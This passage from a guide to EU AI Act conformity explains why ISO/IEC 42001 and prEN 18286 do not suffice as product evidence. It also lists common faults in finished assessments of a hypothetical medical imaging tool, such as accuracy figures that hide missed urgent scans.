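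A cautious maker should start with the text of the Act, then consult the Commission's guidelines and the European drafts. It can use ISO/IEC test methods where they fit the Act's definitions. If it relies on a draft, it should record the draft's date and compare it with the final version once published.

### Why existing ISO/IEC standards do not suffice

The JRC accepts that European standards can build on ISO/IEC work, for example on transparency, robustness and information security. Besides objecting that international standards tend to protect organisations' objectives, it gives several reasons why they are not enough:

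- They often focus on the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act requires evidence about a system or product throughout its life.
- Some contain only guidance, which cannot support a presumption of conformity.
- Those published by 2024 did not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.
- Existing work on data does not cover everything in Article 10. In particular, measures on data should respond to the risks that the maker has identified.

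The JRC also warns against standards with too many abstract requirements. It says the European standards should give clear criteria for choosing and justifying an accuracy threshold, but it does not expect them to set one for every system. A maker can therefore still use a sound ISO/IEC test for tool B, provided the maker explains how the test addresses the risk to patients.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the clearest example of a standard that applies to an organisation rather than a product. It sets requirements for policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and continual improvement. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives. Accredited bodies can certify an organisation, usually for three years with annual checks. According to the Commission's FAQ, the standard's goals and definitions do not align with the quality management system that the Act requires.

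Suppose tool B's maker holds such a certificate when the tool misses 20 urgent scans at the second hospital. The certificate could remain valid if the company investigates the failure and follows its procedures, because the auditors examine how the company manages AI, not the tool's miss rate. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company will deal with the problem, but not that the tool is safe in the meantime.

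EN 18286 is closer to the Act but is also about management. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (October 2025 draft) uses "quality" to mean compliance with regulatory requirements, while the general quality standard ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations. Following EN 18286 helps the maker show that it has the procedures required by Article 17, but it still needs test results to show that tool B is accurate enough under Article 15.

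A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse some of its documents, because the draft standard includes a table showing how the two standards correspond. The draft also lets medical device makers add its requirements to their existing quality systems.

### Common faults in finished assessments

Anyone who reviews a finished assessment can look for these faults before checking the calculations:

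| Fault | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An accuracy figure offered as proof of safety | One percentage, such as "99.0% accurate", with no count of missed urgent scans | The four error counts, and late readings with and without the tool |
| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate offered as proof about a product | The certificate names a company, but the file has no test results for the software version on sale | Results for that version |
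| Undefined conditions | "Safe" or "robust" appears without scanner models, patient groups or image quality | Who set the conditions, and how many of the hospital's 10,000 scans meet them |
| An average that hides a group | One total covers all patients or both hospitals | Results by group and site, with the number of patients in each |
| An organisation's risk tolerance presented as a legal standard | "Within tolerance" appears as the reason for compliance | Who set the limit, when and why, and which further measures the maker rejected |

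These faults show that the evidence is incomplete, not that the tool is dangerous. Tool A was 99.0% accurate and missed 30 urgent scans, but a tool that raised 100 false alarms and missed none would have the same accuracy. The reviewer should therefore ask for the missing figures before rejecting the tool.

A misleading average is especially easy to miss when the overall result has improved, as it would if both hospitals used tool B unchanged. A reviewer can often catch it by checking whether the results cover the groups named in the harm entries. If the file lists discrimination as a possible harm but reports only overall recall, nobody has shown whether discrimination occurs.

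A risk tolerance can be hard to question because the number may be sensible. The NIST framework allows the 10% limit for tool B, but meeting that limit would not satisfy Article 9 of the AI Act if the maker had left out a feasible measure such as the one-hour clock.
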